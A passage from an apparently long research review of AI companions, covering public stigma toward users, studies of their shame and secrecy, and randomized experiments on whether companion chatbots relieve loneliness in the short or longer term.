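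One defender replied that validating a person's feelings is different from validating their behaviour. That distinction is sound, since a chatbot could acknowledge that you are furious with your sister without agreeing that you should never speak to her again. The defender added that people choose AI because of critics who don't listen. Another commenter talked to ChatGPT a lot because friends were less available and didn't "engage deeply". Constant validation may be a poor substitute for a frank friend, but some commenters didn't have such a friend.

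The last theme was money. Commenters asked who owns the fears and desires that people confide to an AI companion, and what would stop a company from using them to influence what users buy or how they vote. One wondered whether a court could subpoena an AI companion to testify against its human partner. Another called targeting lonely people "borderline criminal". Some people in the same threads showed little sign of having thought about these concerns.

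### Ridicule and religion

The topic model put 235 comments, or 2.7%, in a cluster that Shekhar and Mabaso label ridicule, disbelief and scepticism. Its typical words include "lol", "wtf" and "scammers". The true share of mocking comments is probably higher, because "pathetic" was a typical word in the cluster about social decline and many insults contain no word that software would recognise as mocking. Such comments reach the people they describe. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study, one participant recalled reading that people use AI "because no one loves them" and starting to wonder whether what they were doing was okay.

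A cluster of religious language and appeals for help was about four times as large, at 990 comments or 11.6%. Its typical terms include "god", "jesus christ", "need jesus" and "need help". The cluster also gathered ordinary words such as "world", "live" and "talk", so the 11.6% may include secular comments, such as a remark that people need to talk to each other. "Need help" can be a plea, an expression of concern or a taunt.

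Religious writers can be gentler than the phrase "need Jesus" suggests. In *AI Companions*, Baggot, a Catholic priest, writes that in times of stress or alienation these products seem to offer the attentive concern that people "desperately crave". In his subtitle, he asks whether they lessen loneliness or circumvent connection.

### What users write in their own communities

Some people who commented on the video mentioned using AI companions, but there is no way to tell whether most of the commenters use them. Users are easier to find in forums devoted to AI companions on Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) filtered 1.38 million posts down to 3,292, written between 2017 and August 2025, in which people clearly disclosed a romantic or sexual involvement with an AI. Software grouped these posts by topic,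 and the researchers read samples to name the groups.

| Main subject of the post | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical issues | 31% | Bugs, lost accounts, a changed personality after an update |
| Platform rules | 26% | Filters on sexual content, deleted characters, no reply from the company |
| Unwanted chatbot behaviour | 20% | Forgotten "wedding" dates, unwelcome sexual advances |
| Users' own behaviour and its consequences | 17% | Compulsive use, shame, worry about cheating |
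| Happy relationships | 6% | Declarations of love and contentment |

The 6% is not the share of users who are happy. Chang and colleagues assigned each post to a single topic, so a contented user with a software problem counts under technical issues. One person in that group complained that their Replika "wife" was repetitive and forgetful, asked how to make her more lifelike, and added that "she has my heart". People also go to a forum when something breaks, and they may not mention that they are otherwise happy.

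Over the years, posts about happy relationships and about unwanted chatbot behaviour made up a shrinking share of the total, while posts about platform rules grew fastest. About 91% of the people who posted did so only once, so the trend compares different people at different times and doesn't necessarily mean that individual users became less happy. Most of the posts also came from forums about Replika and Character.AI, and changes at those two companies could explain much of the trend.

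Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, measured the emotions people expressed on AI companion forums. He searched for phrases such as "my AI" and "soulmate", which gave him 5,504 posts from eight communities. Three language models from different companies labelled each post, and he used the majority label. Only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search favoured such posts. Of those personal posts, 33% expressed positive emotion, 18% negative and 16% a mixture, while the remaining third contained no emotional language. Among posts mainly about the relationship itself, 37% were positive and 26% were mixed.

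All three models agreed on the writer's emotion in only 55% of posts, so the labels are somewhat rough. Still, positive posts outnumbered negative ones by nearly two to one. This is compatible with the 6% in the other study, because Fabes counted positive feelings regardless of the post's main topic. Neither figure is comparable to the 38.9% for YouTube, which includes any comment with cheerful enough wording.

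Public posts may make these relationships look happier than they are. Users write for a sympathetic audience and may want to defend themselves against stigma, and people whose AI romance went badly may not post about it. Fabes replies that people pretending to be happy would hide their doubts, whereas mixed feelings became more common as posts focused more on the relationship. That is a fair point against deliberate pretence, but it doesn't account for people who never post, and some users avoid public forums altogether. Users interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups because they expected harassment if strangers could see their relationships.

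Users and onlookers also worry about different things. Under the video, people debated whether the love was real and who profited from it. On Reddit, users wanted to know why an update had changed their partner's personality. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a forum for people with AI partners, found that about a fifth of discussions were about fitting the relationship around human ones, including how to tell family members. Shekhar and Mabaso cite research in dedicated companion communities in which fewer than 1% of users raised privacy concerns, and suggest that committed users have already accepted the companies' terms. But some of the Reddit users in Chang and colleagues' sample feared that a data breach would expose their secrets.

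Comments on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, show similar priorities. In *Discussion themes and emotional expressions on Chinese social media*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,398 comments about AI companions. Of these, 13% were about advertisements, payment and limits on use, while only 4% were about privacy, copyright, sensitive content and the protection of minors. The comments were warmer about virtual intimacy and emotional support than about payment or risk. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, 33% of comments were positive, 36% neutral and 31% negative.

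### Three essayists

Some professional writers combine sympathy for users with alarm about the product. Cooperman (2026), in *We Failed Each Other Long Before AI*, asks what people did, or failed to do, that made a machine more appealing than a friend. Her main example is a woman profiled in *The New Yorker* who was grieving a stillborn child. The woman's husband found the subject too painful to discuss, but her AI companion would talk about it whenever she wanted. Cooperman blames busy, judgmental people and an industry that stands to profit. She also thinks the affection is fabricated, compares the bond to a relationship with a teakettle, and fears that people are becoming more like machines.

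The science writer James Gleick is more scornful. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, he writes that the biologist Richard Dawkins "appears to have gone a bit mad" for befriending Claude. Dawkins renamed the chatbot Claudia and was afraid of hurting its feelings. Gleick calls such beliefs a delusion and says technology companies want their machines to influence users because influence is profitable. But he acknowledges that Dawkins keeps up with the philosophical literature on consciousness, so ignorance is not a good explanation for the friendship.

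Lauren Oyler, a novelist, dislikes both AI companions and the way journalists write about their users. In *My AI Boyfriend*, an essay in The Yale Review, she describes getting a Replika boyfriend called Matt at her editor's suggestion. He bored her, yet she felt guilty after telling him she hated him. She detects an "exploitative lust to expose dorks, the bereaved, and the mentally ill" behind the sympathetic tone of many articles about lonely users. She also finds loneliness an unsatisfying explanation for attachment, because people fall in love with unsuitable characters all the time. Gallup's finding that most young people with AI companions also have close human friends partly supports her view. If she is right, the loneliness argument applies to only some of the people who become attached.

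## How are people with AI companions judged, and how does it affect them?

Guingrich and Graziano (2023), in *Chatbots as Social Companions*, asked 135 people who did not use Replika what they thought of relationships with chatbots. One criticised the product, replying, "They're not real relationships at all and shouldn't be sold as such." Another criticised the people who use it, writing that these relationships were "For people with few social skills who cannot make real friends."

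People often assume that if someone with an AI companion lacks social skills, the companion must be harming them. But talking to Replika every night could harm someone with excellent social skills and be harmless for someone with none. In its survey on lonely users, Pew asked only whether chatbots help or hurt them.

Looking down on people who have AI companions is close to what the sociologist Erving Goffman called stigma. In his 1963 book *Stigma*, he described how a discrediting trait can come to dominate how others see a person. For example, colleagues who find out that a nurse has a Replika boyfriend might see her as the woman with the fake boyfriend, even if they also know she runs marathons. Goffman also distinguished people whose trait is already known from people who can still hide it. Most people with an AI companion can hide it, so much of their difficulty is deciding whom to tell.

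Shekhar and Mabaso apply Goffman's idea to the YouTube commenters who call users "delusional" or "creepy". They argue that such labels are social acts, not philosophical arguments, and that they push some people outside the bounds of legitimate love. That seems right about "creepy", but "delusional" is also a checkable factual claim that users don't understand what they are talking to.

### What observers infer

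Psychologists use attribution theory to study how people explain behaviour, especially whether they attribute it to character or circumstances. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users* (2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, uses the theory to organise research on how people judge generative AI users. It separates users' views of themselves from observers' views of them, and judgements of competence from judgements of warmth (roughly, kindness and good intentions).

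The article is about AI use in general, but its theory might also apply to companions. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) interviewed a 23-year-old man who began confiding in ChatGPT after he moved to a new city and felt isolated. He attributes this to the move, but an acquaintance who knows only that he confides in ChatGPT may conclude that he is bad at making friends.

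Experiments have found that people think less of those who use AI in other settings. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes research in which 1,215 people rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants thought worse of the character of people who handed tasks to AI, including personal tasks such as writing wedding vows.

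These results may not apply to AI companions. A groom who has ChatGPT write his vows avoids effort that his bride probably thought she deserved. Telling ChatGPT about a bad day doesn't deprive anyone of anything, unless a partner expected to hear about it. Observers might therefore doubt a companion user's social skills without thinking the user cold or selfish.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people rate someone with an AI friend or partner. Researchers could run a simple one by describing the same woman to randomly chosen groups of readers, changing only whether she spends her evenings talking to an AI companion, writing a diary or messaging friends online. The evidence on stigma comes mostly from people who feel judged. Some can report what others have said to them, but those who have never told anyone can only guess at the reaction, and they may expect more contempt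 than they would get.

### What users say about shame and secrecy

Several of the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, who had all been romantically involved with an AI, described feeling ashamed. One had watched videos mocking people who use AI for emotional support, and felt embarrassed to be talking to a bot "instead of someone real". Another said the worst part was that you can't tell anyone, because "they will say that you are crazy". A third lied to his friends about using AI at all. They had criticised his relationship, but he said they were artists who strongly opposed AI in general, so some of the stigma may be about using AI rather than falling in love with it.

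Other participants judged themselves. A woman felt guilty because she could not separate herself from her companion, and a man who had turned to his during exams wished he "had not needed it". They may have learned to judge themselves this way from other people, but they might have felt the same if nobody had mocked them.

Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 heavy users, half of Replika and half of ChatGPT. About a third reported negative consequences, including shame, so the share who felt ashamed may be smaller. A 32-year-old Replika user would not tell his family or friends because "They would think I am crazy." The word "crazy" also appears in *Bonding With Bot*, a 2021 study of a chatbot for isolated people that predates ChatGPT, in which one user worried about what a friend or colleague would think.

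It is also unfair to many users. About half of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed believed that their companion had genuine humanlike qualities, but the rest were ambivalent and kept in mind that it was an AI, even when they said they loved it.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 Chinese users in intimate relationships with AI, ten of whom also had a human partner. They report that users hide these relationships from friends and family so that nobody will call them "delusional" or emotionally deficient. Several participants were relieved that they didn't have to defend themselves to the interviewers, who also used conversational AI. That probably made their answers franker, though sympathetic interviewers may have made it easier to complain about other people.

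These three studies cover 76 people, all willing to discuss the subject with a researcher. They show that shame and concealment happen, but not how common they are. In the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a 2026 report on young American adults, 30% of those who had a human partner and regularly used an AI romantic companion said their partner knew nothing about it. Another 11% said their partner was only somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly aware.

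Secrecy isn't proof of stigma, however. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which regards such use as a danger to relationships, suggests that users may be embarrassed, fear their partner's reaction or struggle to explain what they do. Many Americans consider an AI romance cheating, which gives users with partners a reason to hide it even if nobody would think them pathetic.

For a few people, the effects of being judged may be severe. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of posts by people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems about using AI for support, quotes someone who relied heavily on AI to recover. The person feared being told that they "should not have survived" because they had needed AI, and wrote that seeing people reject others over AI had left them suicidal and unable to sleep. One post can't establish what caused the crisis, but it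 is a reason to be careful about mocking strangers.

### The study that found no stigma

By contrast, *My Dataset of Love* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) found no evidence of social stigma in interviews with 12 people in China who were dating an AI. The interviewees shared their romances enthusiastically on Xiaohongshu.

How the researchers chose these people probably explains much of the result. To take part, users needed more than 30 posts about life with their AI partner, which excludes anyone who keeps the relationship secret. Even in this group, one woman had to manage trolls in the comments on her AI partner's social media account. Another interviewee, who had no AI partner, said the public did not widely accept such relationships.

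Culture can't explain the difference between these two studies. The same three researchers worked on both, they recruited on the same platform, and some participants appear to be the same people, including a woman who built her own AI partner, called Zero. Chinese users may still face less stigma. Some of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed saw their romance as an extension of otome games, romance video games aimed mainly at women, and this gave them a familiar way to explain it.

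The later study also required public posts or comments, though only ten, and it still found people hiding their relationships offline. Its interviews covered stigma. The earlier study most likely captured how users behave among sympathetic strangers online, and people who post openly there may still hide the relationship from their parents.

### Why users and non-users disagree

Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users from a Reddit forum in early 2023, along with the 135 non-users. Users rated how their relationship with Replika had affected three parts of their lives. Non-users imagined having such a relationship and rated how it would affect them. The scale ran from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral.

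| Effect on | Users' average | Non-users' average |
|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |

Users reported benefits, while non-users expected a nearly neutral effect. Non-users objected to dependence much more strongly than users did. When asked how good or bad it would be to depend on the chatbot a lot, non-users gave an average rating of 2.29 and users gave 3.91.

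Self-selection could produce the gap between users' and non-users' answers even if everyone answered accurately, so the gap alone doesn't show that non-users are prejudiced or that users are fooling themselves. Suppose 1,000 people try Replika, and it helps 200 of them and does nothing for the other 800. Most of the 800 delete the app. A researcher who then visits a forum for Replika users will find mainly people it helped. Their reports will be true, but the researcher will learn little from them about what would happen to the next person who tries it.

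*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports three studies in which participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human. Those who chose the AI expected it to support them about as well as a person would, with better advice and more confidentiality. Those who chose a human expected the human to be better in all three ways.

Guingrich and Graziano also suggest that non-users may have more human relationships to lose. A chatbot might worsen the social life of a woman who sees friends four nights a week but improve that of a man who sees nobody. If so, people who judge users by imagining themselves in the same position will tend to underestimate how much users benefit.

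To learn how AI companions affect people in general, researchers have to assign people at random to use one or not. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with Replika or doing a different daily task.

### Does stigma deepen reliance?

Stigma might make people rely on AI companions more. Someone who expects ridicule tells nobody about the chatbot, so her friends can't ask how it is going or notice that she stays up talking to it until three in the morning. Keeping the secret makes her more distant from them, and she turns to the chatbot more because it is the only place where she doesn't have to hide.

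Several studies provide decent evidence that users conceal their relationships with AI companions. It is much less certain that ridicule makes them withdraw from other people. Interviewees in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reported bad reactions from friends and family, and some had withdrawn from others. But one of them attributed the withdrawal to satisfaction with Replika rather than ridicule, saying they no longer saw the need for "having a social circle".

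The man who lied to his artist friends is the closest thing to a direct example of how shame affects reliance on an AI companion. He left his companion because he was ashamed, felt lonely without it and went back. Shame didn't end his reliance, but it's harder to say whether shame increased it, because he might have been just as lonely if his friends had approved.

Heavy reliance on an AI companion could also be the cause of criticism rather than its effect. One woman Pang and colleagues interviewed said her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse after she began her AI relationships. Their disapproval can't have caused the reliance they were reacting to.

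Many people also keep their troubles from friends for reasons unrelated to AI. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) took problems to chatbots because they didn't want to be the friend who always complains. A woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* was honest with Claude about her depression because she knew her friends preferred her cheerful. These people were holding back before anyone could judge them for using AI, so the shame of needing help may matter more to them than the shame of getting it from a chatbot.

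Stigma can bring users together. The woman who built Zero made friends with other users and said that with their support, she didn't care much what outsiders thought. Another participant contacted users who seemed to have become too closed off with their AI partners. Users might not have sought this human support from each other if everybody else had been more accepting. But it only reaches those who join a community of users, and Pang and colleagues recruited from one.

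A better test would follow new users for a year and ask them every month how judged they feel, whom they have told, how often they see people and how hard it would be to give up the chatbot. If stigma deepens reliance, users should first feel judged, then lose human support, then rely more on the chatbot. Even that pattern could have another cause, such as worsening depression.

An experiment would be more convincing. Shaming people would be unethical, but researchers could try to reduce shame in a randomly chosen half of a group of users. They could invite that half to meetings where people talk openly about their AI companions, and the other half to equally friendly meetings about something else, so that both get the same amount of company. If the open discussions reduced shame, and those users relied on AI less than the others six months later, that would be good evidence that stigma had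 contributed to their reliance.

### Could disapproval do some good?

The opposing view is that disapproval discourages people from a habit that may harm them. The woman who felt guilty about her attachment was trying to break away from it, and her guilt may have helped. Interviews with users also leave out people who never started because of disapproval. Some of the many Americans who told YouGov they would not consider talking to AI for company may be worried about what others would think, but nobody knows how many.

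There is little sign that disapproval leads people who are already attached to AI companions to leave them. Seven of the 16 participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had broken up with an AI companion, and five of them later returned. People who drifted away usually did so because the companion had lost its memory or felt shallow, their exams were over, or they were seeing more of their friends.

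The kind of disapproval people meet probably matters too. A friend who says "you've missed three Fridays and we miss you" is criticising a habit and offering something better, while someone who posts a mocking video only attacks the person. Even kind criticism can fail. The woman whose friends had noticed a change couldn't accept her therapist's advice to rely less on AI, because she felt that her AI partner had to be on her side. But her therapist at least knew her. Strangers who post ridicule can't tell which users are coming to harm, so they shame the man who chats for ten minutes before bed along with the one who has stopped seeing his friends.

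## Does an AI companion relieve loneliness in experiments?

Companies, like users, defend AI companions by saying they relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, describe an interview in which Replika's chief executive and her investors all suggested that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less so. In the spring of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has "fewer than three friends" and wants about 15. Marcus (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says don’t worry about loneliness epidemic*, reports that Zuckerberg thought Meta's chatbots could help make up the difference. FlowingData (2025) quotes him as saying that AI will "probably not" replace meeting people in person.

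Set out in full, the loneliness argument runs like this:

1. Loneliness is common and harmful.
2. Many lonely people cannot readily find human company.
3. AI companions relieve loneliness.
4. They do not make it worse later.
5. So we should accept their use.

Loneliness is common, but nobody knows exactly how common. According to the University of British Columbia news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the World Health Organization has called loneliness a pressing health threat, and surveys suggest that about one in four people worldwide feels lonely. De Freitas and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 60% of Americans are chronically lonely. Chronic loneliness should be rarer than loneliness in general, so the higher American figures probably reflect looser definitions as well as any real difference between countries.

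A former US surgeon general linked loneliness to heart disease, depression, dementia and early death (Fortune, 2025). Some of that link may exist because illness causes loneliness, since people with heart disease or depression tend to go out less. But loneliness is distressing by definition, so it would be worth relieving even if it didn't cause heart disease.

Zuckerberg's figures for how many friends people have and want are weak evidence of loneliness, because someone with two close friends may be content and someone who would like 15 may simply enjoy socializing. *Meta's A.I. Television*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, found that his "three friends" figure resembles a result from a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

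It is harder to say how many lonely people can't find company. Some plainly can't, such as the respondent in Elon's survey whose health keeps them at home. De Freitas and colleagues point out that programmes in which people visit or call the lonely are hard to extend to everyone who lives somewhere remote or has trouble getting about. Others may find human company easier to arrange than they think, and one of the experiments below provides evidence on this.

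The four premises aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because someone could accept that companions comfort lonely people and still object to the companies that sell them. Experiments mainly test whether AI companions relieve loneliness, and offer some evidence on whether they make it worse within a few weeks, so they can't settle the objection to the companies.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

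The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who ran several experiments with chatbots they designed. In the first, they randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
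| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points whether people talked to the AI companion or to another person. Each drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary), which psychologists usually call a small effect.

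De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the AI companion relieved loneliness as well as a human did. They may be right, but the groups had 54 and 46 people, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. The human was also a stranger taking part in the same paid study, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

The comparison with YouTube is weaker than it looks. Loneliness fell by 3 points among the YouTube watchers, which narrowly missed statistical significance in a group of only 37. "Doing nothing" meant spending 15 minutes without a device, a pet or another person. This made people lonelier, so almost any activity would look good by comparison.

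In a second experiment, which lasted a week, the researchers asked 406 people to chat with a companion for 15 minutes a day and 421 others only to report how lonely they felt each day. Among the 314 who finished the week of chatting, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. It fell after the chat on all seven days, with the largest drop on the first.

This shows that the relief continues for at least a week, even as the novelty fades. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the chatbot group, but it did the same among people who only filled in the survey, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline from one day to the next. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being asked every day how you feel may itself seem caring.

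If the chats had a lasting benefit, the chatbot group should have begun each new session less lonely than the survey-only group, which had no chatbot. The published averages show little sign of this. The chatbot group averaged 36.6 before chats over the week, while the survey-only group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The clear advantage appears only in the scores people gave straight after chatting. The researchers wrote in their working paper that AI companions can reduce "loneliness" over a day and a week, but in the later version quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they used the more careful phrase "momentary feelings of loneliness".

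### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think that talking to an AI companion makes people less lonely mainly because they feel heard, meaning they sense that someone has understood them and responded with attention, empathy and respect.

To test this, the researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on the same language model with different instructions. The companion was warm and caring. The assistant helped with any topic but stayed formal and unemotional. The third bot did arithmetic, converted units, corrected grammar and declined all other requests.

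Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the third bot. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the third bot. Statistically, feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than ratings of its competence, such as whether it kept track of the conversation.

The experiment is good evidence that warmth matters, because the researchers assigned it at random, but it is weaker evidence that feeling heard in particular does. The companion also had a name, Jessie, while the other two bots labelled every message as the output of an AI system. People also rated their loneliness and how heard they felt in the same sitting, so someone who had enjoyed the chat might have given positive answers to both.

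Asking people about loneliness both before and after they talk to a friendly chatbot also makes it fairly obvious what the researchers hope to find, so in a last experiment, with 713 people, they asked only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, and those who had used a bot that would discuss only arithmetic and grammar scored 36.9. So the first questionnaire didn't create the effect. But a quarter of an hour with the arithmetic bot is dull and possibly irritating, which may account for part of the 11-point gap.

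In the first experiment, participants also tended to underestimate the benefit, expecting the AI companion to leave them lonelier than it did. This is some reason to doubt the pessimism in Pew's polls about lonely people who use chatbots, although respondents were probably thinking about more than the effects over the next 15 minutes.

### A stranger against a supportive chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues tested whether such moments have a cumulative effect. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many students have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, a third of the students texted another first-year student picked at random. Another third chatted with Sam, an AI companion that the researchers had instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest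 wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted another student, compared with around 2% among both those who talked to the chatbot, Sam, and those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journal writers.

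This fits poorly with the theory that feeling heard is what relieves loneliness. The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, while the students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, because giving it makes them feel that they matter.

A more mundane explanation is that the human partners were potential friends on the same campus. Another student can tell you about a study group or meet you for lunch, and a third of the people with human partners swapped contact details at the end. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, also notes that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. The trial can't separate the benefit of gaining a potential friend from the benefit of mutual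 care.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for the loneliness argument. Students are surrounded by other people who are also looking for company, and the trial suggests that a university could do more for them by pairing them up than by giving them a chatbot. The claim that lonely people can't find human company is therefore doubtful for students, though much more plausible for an 85-year-old man who can't manage the stairs. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says that AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. According to UBC, the researchers also caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

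### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had participants spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering things like a sense of belonging) or relationships with family and friends.

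Guingrich and Graziano's null result is good evidence against a large change in either direction, but not against a small one. Their trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it was likely to detect a difference only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. All the drops in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured were smaller than that.

The groups did differ in one respect. After one week and again after two, people with Replika reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the word-game players). The difference had gone by the third week. Perhaps talking to Replika reminded people of what they were missing. That would be good if it led them to contact friends or family, but may not be if they just went back to Replika. We can't tell from the trial which happened.

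People who wanted company more at the start also tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way said it had helped their relationships more. But their scores on the social health scale were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed, or credited Replika with one that didn't exist.

The trial offers little support for the idea that companion apps are unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot in a follow-up four weeks later. But people who are paid to try Replika are probably not the ones most likely to get hooked on it.

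### Does a warmer chatbot help more?

The largest of these trials varied how much the AI behaved like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that resembled the census population. They asked participants to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British politics.

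People felt slightly better after talking to the warmer versions than to the colder ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the researchers combined questionnaires on loneliness and social connection into a single score, on which people with warm AIs and people with cold ones differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The margin of error excludes a benefit of more than about 0.1, so any lasting effect of warmth on loneliness over the four weeks was tiny. This precision makes the null result much more informative than the one from the Replika trial.

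People did become more attached to the warm versions. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. But the sense that the AI understood them faded in every group, and slightly faster with the warm versions. If relief comes from feeling heard, this may partly explain why the relief doesn't build up.

Kirk and colleagues describe 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency, meaning that over the month these people liked the AI less but minded parting from it more. This isn't a diagnosis, and some people will fit the pattern by chance, since it only requires one rating to fall and another to rise. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm AI rather than politics with a cold one.

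The trial found that warmth made no lasting difference, but because everyone in it used an AI, it doesn't show whether AI conversation in general makes one. To address this, Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once. A month of personal conversations was no better for people's emotional health than a single chat. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two groups, so this comparison is less reliable than the rest of the trial.

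### What went with heavier use

The trial that critics of AI companions cite most readily provides the least evidence on whether companions relieve loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type to it, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

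People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less, whichever version they had. The trial can't show that heavy use made them lonely, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation, not the hours. A woman whose best friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Cathy Mengying Fang has warned against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people, and points out that there was no comparison group without a chatbot, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab's site. Without such a group, the trial also can't show that ChatGPT failed to help.

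### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a conversation, while the trials that found no benefit measured it over weeks. The chatbots also differed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Li's team and Kirk and colleagues each found that the same people, using the same software, had an immediate improvement in mood but no lasting benefit.

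An invented example shows how both results can be true. Ana's loneliness is normally 50 on a 100-point scale. Every evening she talks to her AI companion, and for the next hour her loneliness is only 40. Then she notices how quiet the flat is, and for ten hours it is 51, before it returns to 50. The chat takes off 10 points for one hour, and the quiet flat adds 1 point for ten hours, so they cancel out and her average for the month is exactly 50. Researchers who question her after every chat will record thirty drops of 10 points. Researchers who compare her first morning with her last will record no change. (Even if she slept soundly and felt no worse afterwards, an hour of relief would lower her daily average by only 0.4 points, which no questionnaire would pick up.)

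Temporary relief from loneliness is still worth having. The experiments give much stronger support to the claim that AI companions comfort people for a while than to the claim that they can make up for the friends people lack. In 2025 Justin McLeod, then the chief executive of the dating app Hinge, compared AI friendship to eating fatty food, according to Fortune. Hinge's business depends on people wanting to meet each other, and his comparison also implies that AI friendship does damage. These trials, which last four weeks at most, provide little evidence that companions make people lonelier. Whether they do so over months is a question for observational studies.

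The results also depend on what the companion is compared with. It looks very effective next to a bot that will only discuss grammar, about as effective as writing a sentence in a journal, and less effective than talking with another student. As with Pew's question about lonely users, the right comparison depends on what the chatbot would replace.

These trials also differ from ordinary life in that the participants didn't choose to have a companion. Random assignment makes the results trustworthy, but it also gives chatbots to people who may never have wanted one. Earlier research found that people who choose an AI for emotional support expect more from it than people who choose a human. Someone who has spent a month shaping a Replika character to her taste might get more out of it than a paid volunteer who stops after the required ten minutes, and she might also find it harder to leave.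 A trial could test this by recruiting people who want an AI companion but haven't tried one, then randomly giving half of them access now and half in six months.

Finally, many participants weren't very lonely, which left less room for improvement. The average student in Li's trial rarely felt seriously isolated, and at least six in ten participants in the Replika trial were married, dating or living with a partner. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people who had been lonelier beforehand did find relief. That is encouraging, although people who score unusually high on any questionnaire tend to score lower the next time, whatever they do in between.

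We therefore learn least from these trials about the people for whom the loneliness argument is strongest, those who are very lonely and have little prospect of company. Even for them, a chatbot isn't always the only option. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2021 trial, run during the pandemic, in which trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. After four weeks, those who received the calls were less lonely.

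## What happens to people who use AI companions for months?

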